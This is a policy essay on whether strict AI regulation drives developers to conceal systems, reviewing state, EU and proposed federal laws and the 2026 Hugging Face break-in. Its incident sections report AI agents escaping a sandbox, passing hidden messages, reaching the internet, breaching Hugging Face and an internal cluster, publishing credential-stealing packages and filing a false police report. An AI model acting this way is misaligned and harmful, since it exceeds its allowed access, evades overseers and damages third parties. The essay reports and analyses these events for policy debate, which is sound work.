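# When strict AI rules lead firms to hide their systems from regulators

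## What regulators can see of AI systems now

A few companies build the most capable artificial intelligence systems, and regulators mostly have to ask these companies what a system can do, or whether it exists at all. California, New York and the European Union have passed laws that require large developers to answer some of those questions. Members of the US Congress have drafted further bills, including several that would let the government stop a model and one that would ban a whole class of systems.

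One objection to the stricter bills is that demanding rules and heavy penalties would give developers a reason to hide what their systems can do or where they run them, so regulators would see less than before. Others think that secrecy comes mainly from weak rules, or that it depends on how officials treat the firms that come forward. Judging between these views requires being clear about what "seeing less" means and knowing what firms must show regulators today.

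Suppose a developer finishes a model that is much better than anything on the market at finding and exploiting software flaws. The firm can make the model available to customers or the public (external deployment) and follow any rules that apply to a release. It can use the model for real work only inside the firm, such as on its own code and experiments (internal deployment). It can move the whole activity to a place the regulator does not cover (exit). It can break the rules and hide that it has done so. Or it can shelve the model, so that nobody can use it, though a thief could still steal the files.

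Concealment here means breaking a rule and hiding the breach, or hiding facts that the rule requires a firm to report. It differs from lawful avoidance, which is arranging an activity so that a rule does not apply to it. The same conduct can be either, depending on the rule. If a rule covers only released models, a firm that keeps its model in-house avoids the rule lawfully. If the rule also covers in-house use, the firm must file the required reports, and omitting them is concealment. Officials may know equally little in either case, but the remedies differ. Legislators can fix avoidance by redrafting the rule, while concealment calls for some way of finding out what firms have hidden.

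In-house use of AI is consequential and hard to observe. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) notes that companies often run internal versions with fewer safeguards, including "helpful-only" models that comply with any request, and may allow them to change code or launch training runs. Customers, outside researchers, journalists and competitors examine released models but cannot examine internal ones. The paper contrasts this with nuclear power, where US inspectors work on site with live monitoring data, and with medicines, where companies submit trial protocols before testing starts.

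### Two meanings of "less oversight"

The visible share is the proportion of all regulated activity that the regulator knows about. Reduced oversight can mean a fall in that share or a rise in the total amount of activity that the regulator does not know about. Oversight can improve by one of these measures while worsening by the other.

In an invented example, ten firms each run one powerful system, and the regulator knows about six of them. When a strict rule comes in, three of those six firms comply, two shelve their systems and one hides its system. Of the four firms the regulator didn't know about, two decide the risk is no longer worth it and shut down, and two carry on. In a second version of the example, the rule is mild and gives developers some legal certainty, which draws new systems into the market.

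| | Systems in use | Known to the regulator | Unseen | Visible share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before any rule | 10 | 6 | 4 | 60% |
| After the strict rule | 6 | 3 | 3 | 50% |
| After the mild rule | 15 | 10 | 5 | 67% |

The strict rule lowers both the share of AI systems that regulators can see and the number they can't see, even though one firm responds by hiding, as opponents of strict rules would predict. The mild rule raises both.

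The unseen total matters most to someone who fears that a hidden system will cause a disaster. The share matters more if the goal is for officials to learn from what they observe and write better rules, because a regulator that sees only half the systems, probably the less risky half, will form a distorted picture of the rest. Both measures treat every system as equal, which is a serious simplification. If the one firm that hid its system had the most capable model of the ten, the strict rule may well have made things worse despite the better count.

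The visible share can also mislead when firms move systems abroad. If all four unseen systems in the first row moved, they would no longer count as regulated activity, and the visible share would rise from 60% to 100% without officials learning anything. The unseen total therefore has to include systems abroad that could cause harm across borders.

### What firms must report in late 2026

The United States has no general federal law requiring AI companies to disclose dangerous incidents. Merken and Scarcella (2026), in *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?*, list the older laws that cover some cases. Public companies must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material to investors, all 50 states require notice of certain leaks of personal data, and the Federal Trade Commission can pursue firms that misrepresent how safe their products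 are. But a company that discovers alarming behaviour in testing, with no leak and no effect on investors or consumers, may have no clear obligation to disclose it publicly.

California was the first to fill part of this gap, with the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which became law in September 2025 and has applied since January 2026. "Frontier" models are those at the leading edge of capability, and the heavier duties fall on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. These firms must publish a framework for assessing and managing catastrophic risks. They must also send the state confidential summaries, normally every quarter, of the risks they find in their internal use of their models. Developers must report critical safety incidents to the governor's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, according to A&O Shearman's *New York enacts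 Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*.

The law's rationale is that companies hold most of the expertise, so the state should let them design their own precautions and then check their claims. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) describes the law as a way of generating evidence for later policy and reports that it has already inspired similar laws in New York and Illinois. The checking is the weaker part so far. Kwon and Casper point out that California receives summaries but not the underlying test data, keeps no register of the developers it covers, and has no independent way to verify what they submit. The law does protect certain employees who report problems, which gives officials one source other than management.

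SB 53's penalties are small for companies of this size. The cap is $1 million per violation, or about 0.2% of annual revenue for a firm just over the revenue threshold.

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, the RAISE Act, is close to California's law but asks for more, and sooner. It does not apply yet. Governor Kathy Hochul signed a first version in December 2025 and a substantial set of amendments on 27 March 2026, and the amended law takes effect on 1 January 2027. From that date, under the section on New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026) page, no large frontier developer may "develop, deploy, or operate" a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement on file. The wording reaches a model that nobody outside the firm has ever used. The law firm DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI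 Developers* (2026) sets out the other main duties:

- Developers must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of determining that one has occurred, or of learning enough to reasonably believe so. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority.
- Large developers must submit a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use every three months, unless they agree another schedule with the state.
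- Developers may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models. They may redact published documents, for example to protect trade secrets, but must keep the full versions for five years.

"Catastrophic risk" here means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident of certain kinds, such as a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight. The definition of a reportable incident is also fairly narrow. Theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) counts only if it results in death or bodily injury.

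The March amendments considerably reduced the penalties for firms that fail to report. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* records that the maximum for a first violation is now $1 million, down from $10 million, and that repeat violations can cost up to $3 million, a tenth of the earlier limit. A 2026 bill in the New York State Senate would amend the law again but keep the lower limits. A large developer that fails to file its disclosure statement faces a separate penalty of $1,000 a day, which is trivial for a company with half a billion dollars in revenue. New York will learn from registration who the developers are, but not what systems they run internally.

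The European Union's AI Act has a wider reach and much larger fines. Its duties for general-purpose models, which can perform many kinds of task, took effect on 2 August 2025. A Code of Practice published the month before sets out how signatories can comply. Kwon and Casper think the Act probably covers internal deployment, since it applies when a firm puts a system into service for its "own use", with a narrow exception for systems that exist solely for scientific research. However, a developer must provide a detailed report on a model when it places the model on the market, whereas the main document for a purely internal system is a high-level safety and security framework. Developers must report serious incidents throughout a model's life.

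As adopted in 2024, the Act allows the European Commission, from 2 August 2026, to fine providers of general-purpose models up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a firm with a turnover of €10 billion, the maximum fine would be €300 million. A big developer could treat the maximum fine under California's SB 53 as a routine expense but could hardly do so with the European one, and this difference is large enough to matter for any argument about strictness.

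So if the developer in the example used its model only in-house this December, California would receive a summary of the risks the firm had itself identified, and the EU would have a general framework if the firm came within its reach. Neither would have an independent account of what the model can do. (There is also room to argue over when in-house use counts at all, since SB 53 does not define the word "extensively".)

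### The federal proposals

Congress has been debating stronger controls since July 2026, when OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face. None of the proposals is law yet. They range from reporting duties much like California's to prison sentences, and they differ most on what the government could stop and whose approval would be required.

The mildest proposal is the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, a discussion draft from June 2026. According to Rep. Lori Trahan's *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act Section-by-Section Summary*, large developers would have to publish frameworks, report critical incidents within 15 days (24 hours if lives were in imminent danger), and hire licensed outside auditors. Fines could reach $1 million a day. The draft would protect whistleblowers and, for three years, override state laws on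 AI model development. Its frontier-safety part includes no power to halt a model.

That part now has a successor with stronger enforcement provisions, the FRONTIER Act. It is a stand-alone bill drawn from the larger draft (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*). Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it with four colleagues on 23 July 2026 as H.R. 9925. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) page shows its referral to two House committees and no later action as of early September. Eleven AI bills cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by 17 September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

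The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would cut the incident deadline to 72 hours, require quarterly summaries of risk from internal use, and make the theft of weights reportable even if no one was hurt. The largest developers, those with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years, would have to retain a licensed verification organisation. These verifiers would have access to unredacted records, staff and systems, and would report to the government at least every six months. This would change what officials can see, because the information would no longer pass through the developer's own summary first.

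The bill would also create an emergency power. Under Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), the Secretary of Commerce could suspend the development, deployment or internal use of a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one 90, with renewal only on a fresh finding. Defying an order could cost $10 million per violation per day, so a firm that ignored a provisional order for 45 days could owe $450 million. Wilful violations would be crimes. Breaches of the reporting duties could cost $1 million per violation per day, so failing to report a single incident for a year could cost $365 million. In California, the same failure could cost $1 million if a court treated it as one violation.

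Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has circulated a draft bill that falls between the discussion draft and the FRONTIER Act. The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* (2026) describes a power to suspend a model when there is an imminent threat to more than 50 people or of more than $1 billion in damage. The Commerce Department would first have to persuade a federal judge in Washington, D.C., whereas under the FRONTIER Act the Secretary could issue the order first and defend it afterwards. Both bills would leave only one way to stop a model on these grounds, and both would override some state laws. The federal government already has at least one blunter tool in export controls. Anthropic said that these restrictions cut off access to two of its models on 12 June 2026, and that it restored access on 1 July after the government lifted them.

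The Senate draft is harder to place because its negotiators, Republicans John Thune and Ted Cruz and Democrat Amy Klobuchar, had published no text by mid-September. *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks* (Rozen, 2026) reported that the draft would create a "duty of care" requiring developers to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of certain models, and a company could challenge the decision in federal court. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) adds that the extent of the government's power was still under discussion and that the negotiators disagreed over who should run the safety tests. The talks had stalled by 29 September. Cruz told Everett and Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, that any committee vote would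 have to wait for the session after the November election.

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, goes much further than all of these. It would forbid anyone to develop or deploy a system that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. It would also pause advanced AI development until a new cabinet-level agency had rules and review processes in place. According to the sponsors' summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, penalties would include up to 20 years in prison for individuals who violate or try to circumvent the bans, and a "corporate death penalty", meaning the dissolution of the firm.

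A ban like this changes the developer's choice more than any fine does. If a firm's new model met the definition, the firm could no longer release it or use it in-house, even with full disclosure. Quietly shelving the model might not be enough either, since the new agency would supervise the destruction of any superintelligent system. The firm could only give up the model, try to take it abroad, or hide it. Its own staff would probably be the first to know that the model met the definition.

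## The view that strict rules drive AI out of sight

People who expect strict AI rules to backfire predict different outcomes. The AI researcher Nora Belrose gave an early and fairly complete version of the argument in *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire* (2023), written for an online debate about whether governments should halt work on more powerful models. Belrose argued that a pause in some Western countries would push research "underground, and to countries with looser regulations and safety requirements". Illegal labs would form in the countries that had paused and use hardware abroad, while the least safety-conscious researchers would join foreign labs, some by working remotely.

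The illegal labs would be an example of concealment and the departing researchers an example of exit, which call for different remedies. To counter concealment, officials need better ways of finding things out, such as inspections, protection for employees who talk, or lower penalties for firms that come forward. Those measures don't help with a lab that has moved to another country, perhaps openly. In that case, a government has to rely on treaties, its control of supplies the lab still needs, such as chips, or conditions for selling in its own market.

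Several critics of the 2026 ban bill instead predict that foreign competitors will pull ahead even if no American firm hides its systems or relocates. In the ITIF statement *Sanders-Casar AI Ban Would Sacrifice American Innovation* (2026), the think tank's president, Daniel Castro, warns that China "will not stop developing advanced AI simply because the United States does". The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus wants an AI agency and is open to a temporary pause, but he objects in *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* (2026) that a permanent, unilateral ban would guarantee "leaving the US behind". Both could be right even if US regulators can still see every system they could see before. If foreign systems can do harm across borders, progress abroad does add to what US regulators can't see, but that supports international rules at least as much as mild domestic ones.

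*Misaligned Incentives in Pause Scenarios* (2026), a forum post by a supporter of an AI pause, reports an explicit prediction of concealment from a casual conversation with a contributor to Anima Labs who goes by antra. Antra thought no government could regulate the training of new systems for more than three or four years before somebody defected. After the conversation, the supporter became more wary of a pause but still hoped that a carefully prepared one could work.

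### The argument and its weak points

The strongest version of the view combines points from several writers, few of whom hold all of them:

1. Strict rules raise the cost of being seen.
2. AI work leaves fewer outward traces than a factory does.
3. Firms can therefore carry on privately or elsewhere.
4. Those who carry on unseen are the less careful ones.
5. The regulator loses both its view of the activity and the firms' cooperation.

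Few people dispute that strict rules make openness more burdensome for firms. *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm* (2025) argues that as obligations grow, firms have reason to replace regulated practices with "adjacent, less visible alternatives", and treats this as a rational adaptation. Castro (2026), in *Pre-Approval for AI Models Would Slow Innovation Without Improving Safety*, adds delay as another burden. Developers often produce new models within months, whereas federal safety reviews of new aircraft take five to nine years.

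A ban makes disclosure even riskier for firms. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) points out that the Sanders-Casar bill would forbid even possessing a system with any of six "precursor" traits. The first is the ability to automate or greatly accelerate AI research, and the bill's sponsors say that today's models can automate it. Reason objects that the bill is too broad, but the same reading implies that the leading labs would have illegal models the day the law took effect.

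But getting caught is also worse for a firm under strict rules. *Why a research ban?*, from the If Anyone Builds It website, which accompanies a book arguing for a halt to superintelligence development, estimates that if publishing new algorithms were a crime, about 99.9% of people and "nearly all corporations" would refrain from it. The estimate isn't based on data, but it is plausible that a ban would deter large companies, because many of their employees would know about a breach and their investors would suffer from it.

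Antra replies that AI is useful even in secret. A country has to reveal a hidden weapon to deter anyone, but a firm can use a hidden model without revealing it. Kwon and Casper lend this some support, observing that the first company to reach transformative capabilities in-house "gains compounding advantages" in research or operations. The temptation to hide a model must depend on how the firm makes its money. It can use a hidden model to speed up its own work, but it can't openly sell access to the model or show it to investors. Concealment is therefore less attractive to a company that relies on subscriptions than to one with another source of income, or to a state-backed lab.

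The physicist Steven Koonin gives the fullest defence of the claim about missing traces in a Hoover Institution paper, *Regulating AI Development* (2026). He compares AI with two older dangers. Nuclear programmes need large plants and rare materials, which satellites and inspectors can detect. Biological weapons need much less, but companies that synthesise DNA can screen orders for dangerous sequences. Koonin finds no equivalent way to detect AI development. The chips are sold commercially, anyone with a copy of a model can send it across the world in seconds, and a 70-billion-parameter model training on a rented cluster is "indistinguishable from a weather-forecasting workload".

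But a model of that size is small by the standards of the leading developers. Those companies are few and well known, so a regulator can find them without satellite images, demand documents and question staff. Koonin more or less accepts this. He expects compliance in democratic societies to be "genuine and observable", and recommends that the US require frontier labs to keep detailed records of capabilities, tests and incidents for a government body to examine. He objects to requiring approval before release and to the hope of controlling development worldwide. The lack of traces is therefore a much better reason to worry about secret programmes in other countries than about an American company hiding a model from Washington.

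Defenders of the view can answer that AI development is becoming harder to detect. Belrose assumed that the computing power a given sum buys would keep doubling every two and a half years, a sixteenfold increase in ten years. Software is improving too. California's law counts a model as "frontier" only if its training took more than 10^26 operations. Recommendations for amending that law, which accompany the Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, expect models below the threshold to surpass today's frontier in the near future. *If Anyone Builds It* concedes that if ordinary consumer hardware ever sufficed to train powerful AI, enforcement would have to become onerous and would fail sooner. Both sides therefore agree on the trend, but Belrose treats it as a reason not to try a pause, while advocates of a ban want to outlaw research into more efficient algorithms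 as well.

Carrying on privately can be lawful when a rule covers only released models. Going elsewhere is harder than it sounds, but Koonin writes that an AI lab that found supervision intolerable "could relocate, distribute, or open-source". Koonin contrasts AI labs with banks, which supervisors can control because a bank needs a charter, deposit insurance and access to the central bank. Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold include withdrawal in a simple model of regulation, summarised from their article *AI regulation* (2025). A government sets a rule, firms comply or evade, the government steps up enforcement or tolerates the evasion, and firms may then withdraw from the market. Firms are more likely to comply when evasion would cost more or when they fear tougher rules later. As an example of withdrawal, they cite Google and Meta leaving China rather than accepting its censorship laws. They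 also note that Meta and Apple have delayed or avoided launching their latest AI models in Europe.

The companies in these cases gave up customers, a much smaller step than moving a laboratory. Evasion in this model is also mostly visible, because the non-compliant products stay on the market where anyone can find them. AI labs are less free of their home government than Koonin suggests. The June export controls on Anthropic showed that Washington can take a model away from the public without a licensing law. A lab that did move might face regulators at its destination too. Abiri notes in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) that China's own rules held back Baidu's chatbot ERNIE-Bot for about six months. A threat to leave can also be a bargaining move. Lancieri and his co-authors describe companies playing jurisdictions off against each other to shape the rules as well as to escape them.

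Koonin's best answer is that nobody has to move, because thousands of people around the world are already developing capable systems outside any one country's jurisdiction. Supporters of a ban accept much of this. ControlAI's *Datacenter Bans or AI Deregulation?* says that even stopping US corporations from building superintelligence anywhere in the world would not be enough, since others could still build it abroad. It proposes prohibiting superintelligence itself, with a ban that also binds adversaries. When a commenter defended a national pause as a stop-gap until stronger international regulation, Belrose replied that nobody is entitled to assume such regulation will follow. Belrose thinks a global pause is unlikely, and also undesirable because the institutions needed to enforce it could lead to permanent tyranny.

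The evidence is weakest for the claim that hidden labs would be less careful. Belrose writes that illegal labs would "presumably" put much less emphasis on safety, but offers no data. The reasoning is that people willing to break a safety law probably care less about safety, and that a hidden lab can't invite outside testers or compare notes with other firms. However, a very broad ban would give careful firms something to hide too, so the hidden group would be more mixed. Hidden labs would also have a strong motive to avoid accidents that could expose them, though this wouldn't lead them to look for subtler problems. Belrose is probably right about the average hidden lab, but hidden labs would also do less, because they could not recruit openly or learn from researchers who kept their results secret, and there would be fewer of them than the legal labs they replaced.

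### Whether regulators lose cooperation

Most major developers already take part in voluntary testing with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body. Castro thinks a licensing regime would spoil this relationship. He describes the United States as "poised to be a collaborator" and the European Union, whose law relies on obligations and penalties, as "an adversary". European officials have complained about being left out of some frontier testing. If this difference in approach explains their exclusion, strict rules have already limited what European officials can learn about frontier systems.

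The events of summer 2026 fit this account poorly. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, describes what followed the export controls imposed on Anthropic on 12 June. Two weeks later, OpenAI announced that it had shown the government its plans and the capabilities of its next model, GPT-5.6, before launch. At the government's request, it then gave access only to a small group of partners, whose participation it had shared with officials. Officials cleared a broad release in early July. The think tank considers the arrangement voluntary "in name only" and objects to the secrecy and discretion involved. These are serious objections, but the government did learn about the model early. OpenAI also reported July's break-in at Hugging Face to the European regulator, although it is debatable whether the AI Act required a report.

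Defenders of the view can point to what OpenAI did not report. In May 2026 its agents flooded RubyGems, a public software registry, with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal users' credentials. According to the Institute for Law & AI, OpenAI didn't report this to the European regulator, and it has not said whether it reported a June breach of an Australian government health portal. The Institute suggests this may be partly because the scope of the reporting duty is uncertain. If so, clarifying the rule would help more than relaxing it. The GPT-5.6 episode is also limited as evidence, because OpenAI wanted to sell that model and had to deal with the government to do so, while a firm content to keep a model in-house would not have to.

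### The search for a documented case

A short search of news reports and policy writing found no documented case of a frontier developer hiding a model because of a strict AI rule. This is only weak evidence that it has never happened, since successful concealment would go unreported.

The nearest case concerns the US ban on selling Nvidia's most advanced chips to China. In December 2025, Bloomberg's *DeepSeek Has Used Banned Nvidia Chips, The Information Says* relayed a report, based on unnamed sources, that the Chinese developer DeepSeek was using smuggled chips. In February 2026, a senior US official told Reuters that DeepSeek had trained its forthcoming model on the banned chips and would probably remove the technical signs of this (*China's DeepSeek trained AI model on Nvidia's best chip despite US ban*). The official also expected the company to say publicly that it had used Huawei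 chips, according to The Standard's *DeepSeek withholds latest AI model from US chipmakers including Nvidia sources say*.

If the allegations are true, a strict rule did lead an AI developer to hide something important. But DeepSeek was about to release the model itself, and it operates in China, where the government has little reason to help enforce an American rule. A US company hiding a model from a US regulator would be in a very different position.

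Italy's temporary ban on ChatGPT in 2023 led to another kind of hidden activity. In *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023) compared the hourly output of more than 8,000 programmers in Italy and other European countries. Output in Italy fell by about half in the first two business days after the ban, then recovered. Data on Google searches and on Tor, a network that disguises a user's location, showed a significant rise in the use of tools to bypass internet restrictions. So a ban can quickly drive use out of sight when users have an easy workaround and face little personal risk, but a developer hiding a frontier model has neither advantage.

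### What would show that the view is right

Finding one hidden model would show only that concealment can happen. To show that strict rules reduce oversight, defenders of the view would need to find that firms withheld facts they had previously shared, or would have shared under a milder rule, and that this loss outweighed what officials learned from the firms that complied. They would also have to count models that firms shelved because of the rule, giving more weight to the most capable ones. To show that strict rules drive firms away, they would need to find actual training work or research teams that moved because of a rule to places where officials could see less of them.

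They would also have to separate the effect of strictness from that of poor detection, since a firm that expects never to be caught may ignore a mild rule too. Current laws offer one possible test. The same large developers may have to report incidents to both California, where penalties are small, and the European Commission, whose fines can be far larger. If fear of penalties drives concealment, developers should report things to California that they withhold from the Commission. A fair comparison would need incidents that both laws clearly cover, and there may be few of these now. Only officials could make this comparison, because the reports are largely confidential, but the Institute for Law & AI notes that the AI Act allows European regulators to share such information with their American counterparts.

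## The view that firms stay hidden because rules are weak

People who favour binding rules think AI developers are already much less open than those who warn about strict rules tend to assume. Developers keep a great deal to themselves, and they would have reasons to do so even if no regulator existed. A rival that learns how good an unreleased model is may speed up its own work. Customers may leave after reading about a failure, and anyone the failure harmed can quote the account in court. Making a rule milder removes none of these reasons. Officials may see very little under a light rule, so a strict rule should be judged by whether they would see even less.

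If one developer publishes a list of its models' failures while its competitors publish nothing, it looks like the dangerous one. Requiring every developer to report failures removes that disadvantage. But the penalty for not reporting must exceed what a firm loses by reporting, and officials need inspection powers to make that penalty likely.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

The fullest evidence for this view comes from the July 2026 break-in. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the company was testing how well several models could hack. The test had 898 tasks for AI agents, which are models that use software tools to carry out work. Each task required an agent to exploit a piece of software and retrieve a hidden answer, and 198 of the tasks had never been solved by any OpenAI model.

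The agents were supposed to work separately and offline. Some found a way to leave each other messages on an internal server that stored software packages, and to reach the internet through it. Agents that were stuck then looked for answers elsewhere and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that, according to the state's later lawsuit, about 700 agents took part over roughly two and a half days. Hugging Face found that the agents had accessed five customer datasets.

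Knowledge of this spread slowly, even within OpenAI. Most of the dates below come from the company's own account, but the 27 June alert comes from Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | Event | Who knew |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | A team sees an agent using the message board and reaching the internet | That team |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool flags suspicious activity, which staff trace to the message board; the test continues | On-call staff |
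| 5–8 July | OpenAI rebuilds the server after an outage and restarts its tests | Security leaders, who were unaware of the message board |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the attack | The public, but not OpenAI's part in it |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects an alert on its own systems to the attack | OpenAI |
| 21 July | OpenAI announces its involvement | The public |
| 28 July | OpenAI discloses that one of the models was for internal use only | The public |

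In its first statement, OpenAI (2026) attributed the attack to GPT-5.6 Sol and "an even more capable pre-release model". A week later it clarified that the second model was a research prototype it had never intended to release. By late August it was calling the prototype the main driver of the attack. Outsiders seem to have learned of the prototype only because it had helped attack another company.

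They could not have learned much about the risk from OpenAI's products either. The company had tested the models without the safeguards it applies to released ones, partly to measure their full hacking ability. In later experiments, OpenAI found that the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold under the settings it uses for ChatGPT. It also had software that checks a model's written reasoning for signs of misconduct, but didn't run it on these tests. OpenAI estimates that the software's current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

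OpenAI was fairly open once it had acknowledged its role. It published a technical report, admitted that early signals should have prompted a faster response, and let two outside research groups, METR and Redwood Research, investigate the models' behaviour. This counts against the claim that firms disclose only what the law compels them to. But Hugging Face had already announced the attack, and when a firm's agents never leave its own network, there is no outside victim to make the incident public. Between 13 and 19 July, the same agents gained full administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters. If they had stayed inside OpenAI's network, the company could probably have kept the incident private.

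### California's lawsuit

State officials wanted more than OpenAI was publishing. The Alabama Attorney General's Office (2026) announced a subpoena on 24 August, two days before OpenAI's full report. More incidents then came out in stages. *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* (Constantin, 2026) covered one involving a German wiki and noted that the European code OpenAI had signed sets reporting deadlines, but none for this kind of event. On 16 September the company disclosed six more (Fried and Sabin, 2026, *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*).

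California opened a formal investigation into OpenAI in September and served its own subpoena on the 30th. *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (California Attorney General's Office, 2026) describes an inquiry into incidents resulting from OpenAI's operations and models, alongside wider monitoring of the industry's compliance with state law. Duball's *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* reports that OpenAI said the same day it had sent notices to 100 outside organisations that its models had affected, for example by bypassing their security controls or disrupting their services.

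California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November. The *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI knowingly tested dangerous models without adequate safeguards and misled the public about its precautions. The state says OpenAI recently admitted to investigators that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. According to Xinhua, the complaint also states that the company had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents.

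The state also accuses OpenAI of obstructing the investigation. It says the company refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about and answered the subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outside parties.

The two sides disagree about how OpenAI found out about the attack. According to the complaint, OpenAI has said it learned from Hugging Face, days later, that it had lost control. In its published account, OpenAI says it found out through its own monitoring, which raised an alert on 19 July. In both versions, OpenAI understood what its agents had done only after Hugging Face announced the attack.

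OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, replied that the company had made "an extensive and transparent effort" to understand and address the problem. He said the suit appeared to single out OpenAI over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified (The Straits Times, *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, 2026).

Another lawsuit lends the second point some support. Four days earlier, advocacy groups had sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) cites reports that several developers were investigating dozens, then hundreds, then thousands of similar events. The press attributed one of them, a false report to the Philadelphia police, to an Anthropic model. If such events are this common, OpenAI may be in court partly because its failures are better known than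 its rivals', which is a good argument for requiring every developer to report.

California's suit relies on unfair-competition and public-nuisance law, neither of which is specific to AI. The first prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and the second covers interference with rights that a community shares. The state wants court orders to end the alleged practices, the surrender of any resulting profits, and a civil penalty of $2,500 per violation for each defendant. If a court counted one violation by each of the two defendants in each of 80 incidents, the penalties would total $400,000. A court could count violations differently and reach a much larger sum, but the orders probably matter more to OpenAI than the penalties.

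### What the two counts can support

Both numbers are allegations that no court has tested. If they are right, the public knew about at most a third of the incidents that OpenAI had acknowledged to the state. The state obtained the larger figure during an investigation backed by subpoenas, and the public learned of it because the state then sued. This fits the view that firms disclose more when somebody with legal powers asks.

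The gap of more than 50 incidents doesn't measure what OpenAI hid from regulators. OpenAI gave investigators the higher number, and publishing an incident is different from reporting it to an official. The company may have sent confidential reports, under California's SB 53 or to the European Commission, that appear in neither count. The gap also doesn't prove that OpenAI broke a reporting duty, because these laws cover only certain kinds of incident.

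Timing and definition may also explain some of the difference. IANS's *OpenAI alerts over 100 organisations of AI agent incidents* (2026) describes a review of roughly 50 petabytes of data, which OpenAI had said could take months. OpenAI may have found some incidents too recently to publish them, or considered them too minor. "Loss of control" could mean anything from an agent opening a forbidden web page to the attack on Hugging Face, which in early October OpenAI still ranked as the most severe case it had found.

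If officials had known only about the 27 public incidents out of 80, a strict reporting law would have left them worse informed only if it had pushed disclosure below about 34%. Even if OpenAI had hidden half of its incidents in response to the law, officials would still have learned of 40. But if confidential reports had already told them about 60, they would have learned of 20 fewer under the same law. The argument about existing secrecy therefore depends on what officials receive in private, which can't be determined from the public figures.

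People who expect strict rules to backfire can also find support in this case. OpenAI published its most detailed account in August, before California opened its formal investigation. The redactions and refusals that California alleges came later, when the company was dealing with an office that could sue it. A firm facing a possible lawsuit has good reason to say as little as possible, and its lawyers would probably insist on it. But the threat of a lawsuit came from general laws that apply to every business, so repealing the AI rules would not have removed it. A statute that listed exactly what a developer must hand over might have left less to dispute than a broad subpoena did.

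### Proposals for a wider duty

Two proposals follow from this view. One, from the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal policy institute in New York, concerns private uses of advanced models. A duty to tell officials about powerful models in private use could have put OpenAI's prototype on record weeks before the attack, since the company began the relevant training runs in May and June.

Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group in Washington, has made a proposal on disclosing the role AI plays in building new models. That role is even harder for outsiders to observe than a break-in, because no other company finds an intruder in its servers when a model writes code or runs experiments for its successor. Yet officials need the information to judge how quickly a firm's capabilities might grow. AI's role is also hard to describe on a form. AI could write nearly all of a lab's code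 while people still chose every experiment, or it could write less of the code and make more of the decisions. If the question is loosely worded, a developer could answer truthfully and reveal almost nothing.

The main alternative this autumn was a nonbinding framework. Duball reports that OpenAI and other developers agreed on it with the White House, and that it calls for more internal oversight and independent audits. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg had circulated a preliminary version before the companies' chief executives met President Trump. OpenAI's Chris Lehane said afterwards that the companies would have to make the commitments more specific. Supporters of a legal duty would object that the framework lets developers set their own obligations, although independent audits could reveal more than a firm's summary of itself.

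### Whether a duty would produce only paper

A firm can satisfy a reporting duty with documents that nobody outside it can check. If California's description is accurate, its attorney general received mostly public or redacted material despite having subpoenas, a specific incident to ask about and press attention. A small office that collects routine summaries from several developers would probably do no better.

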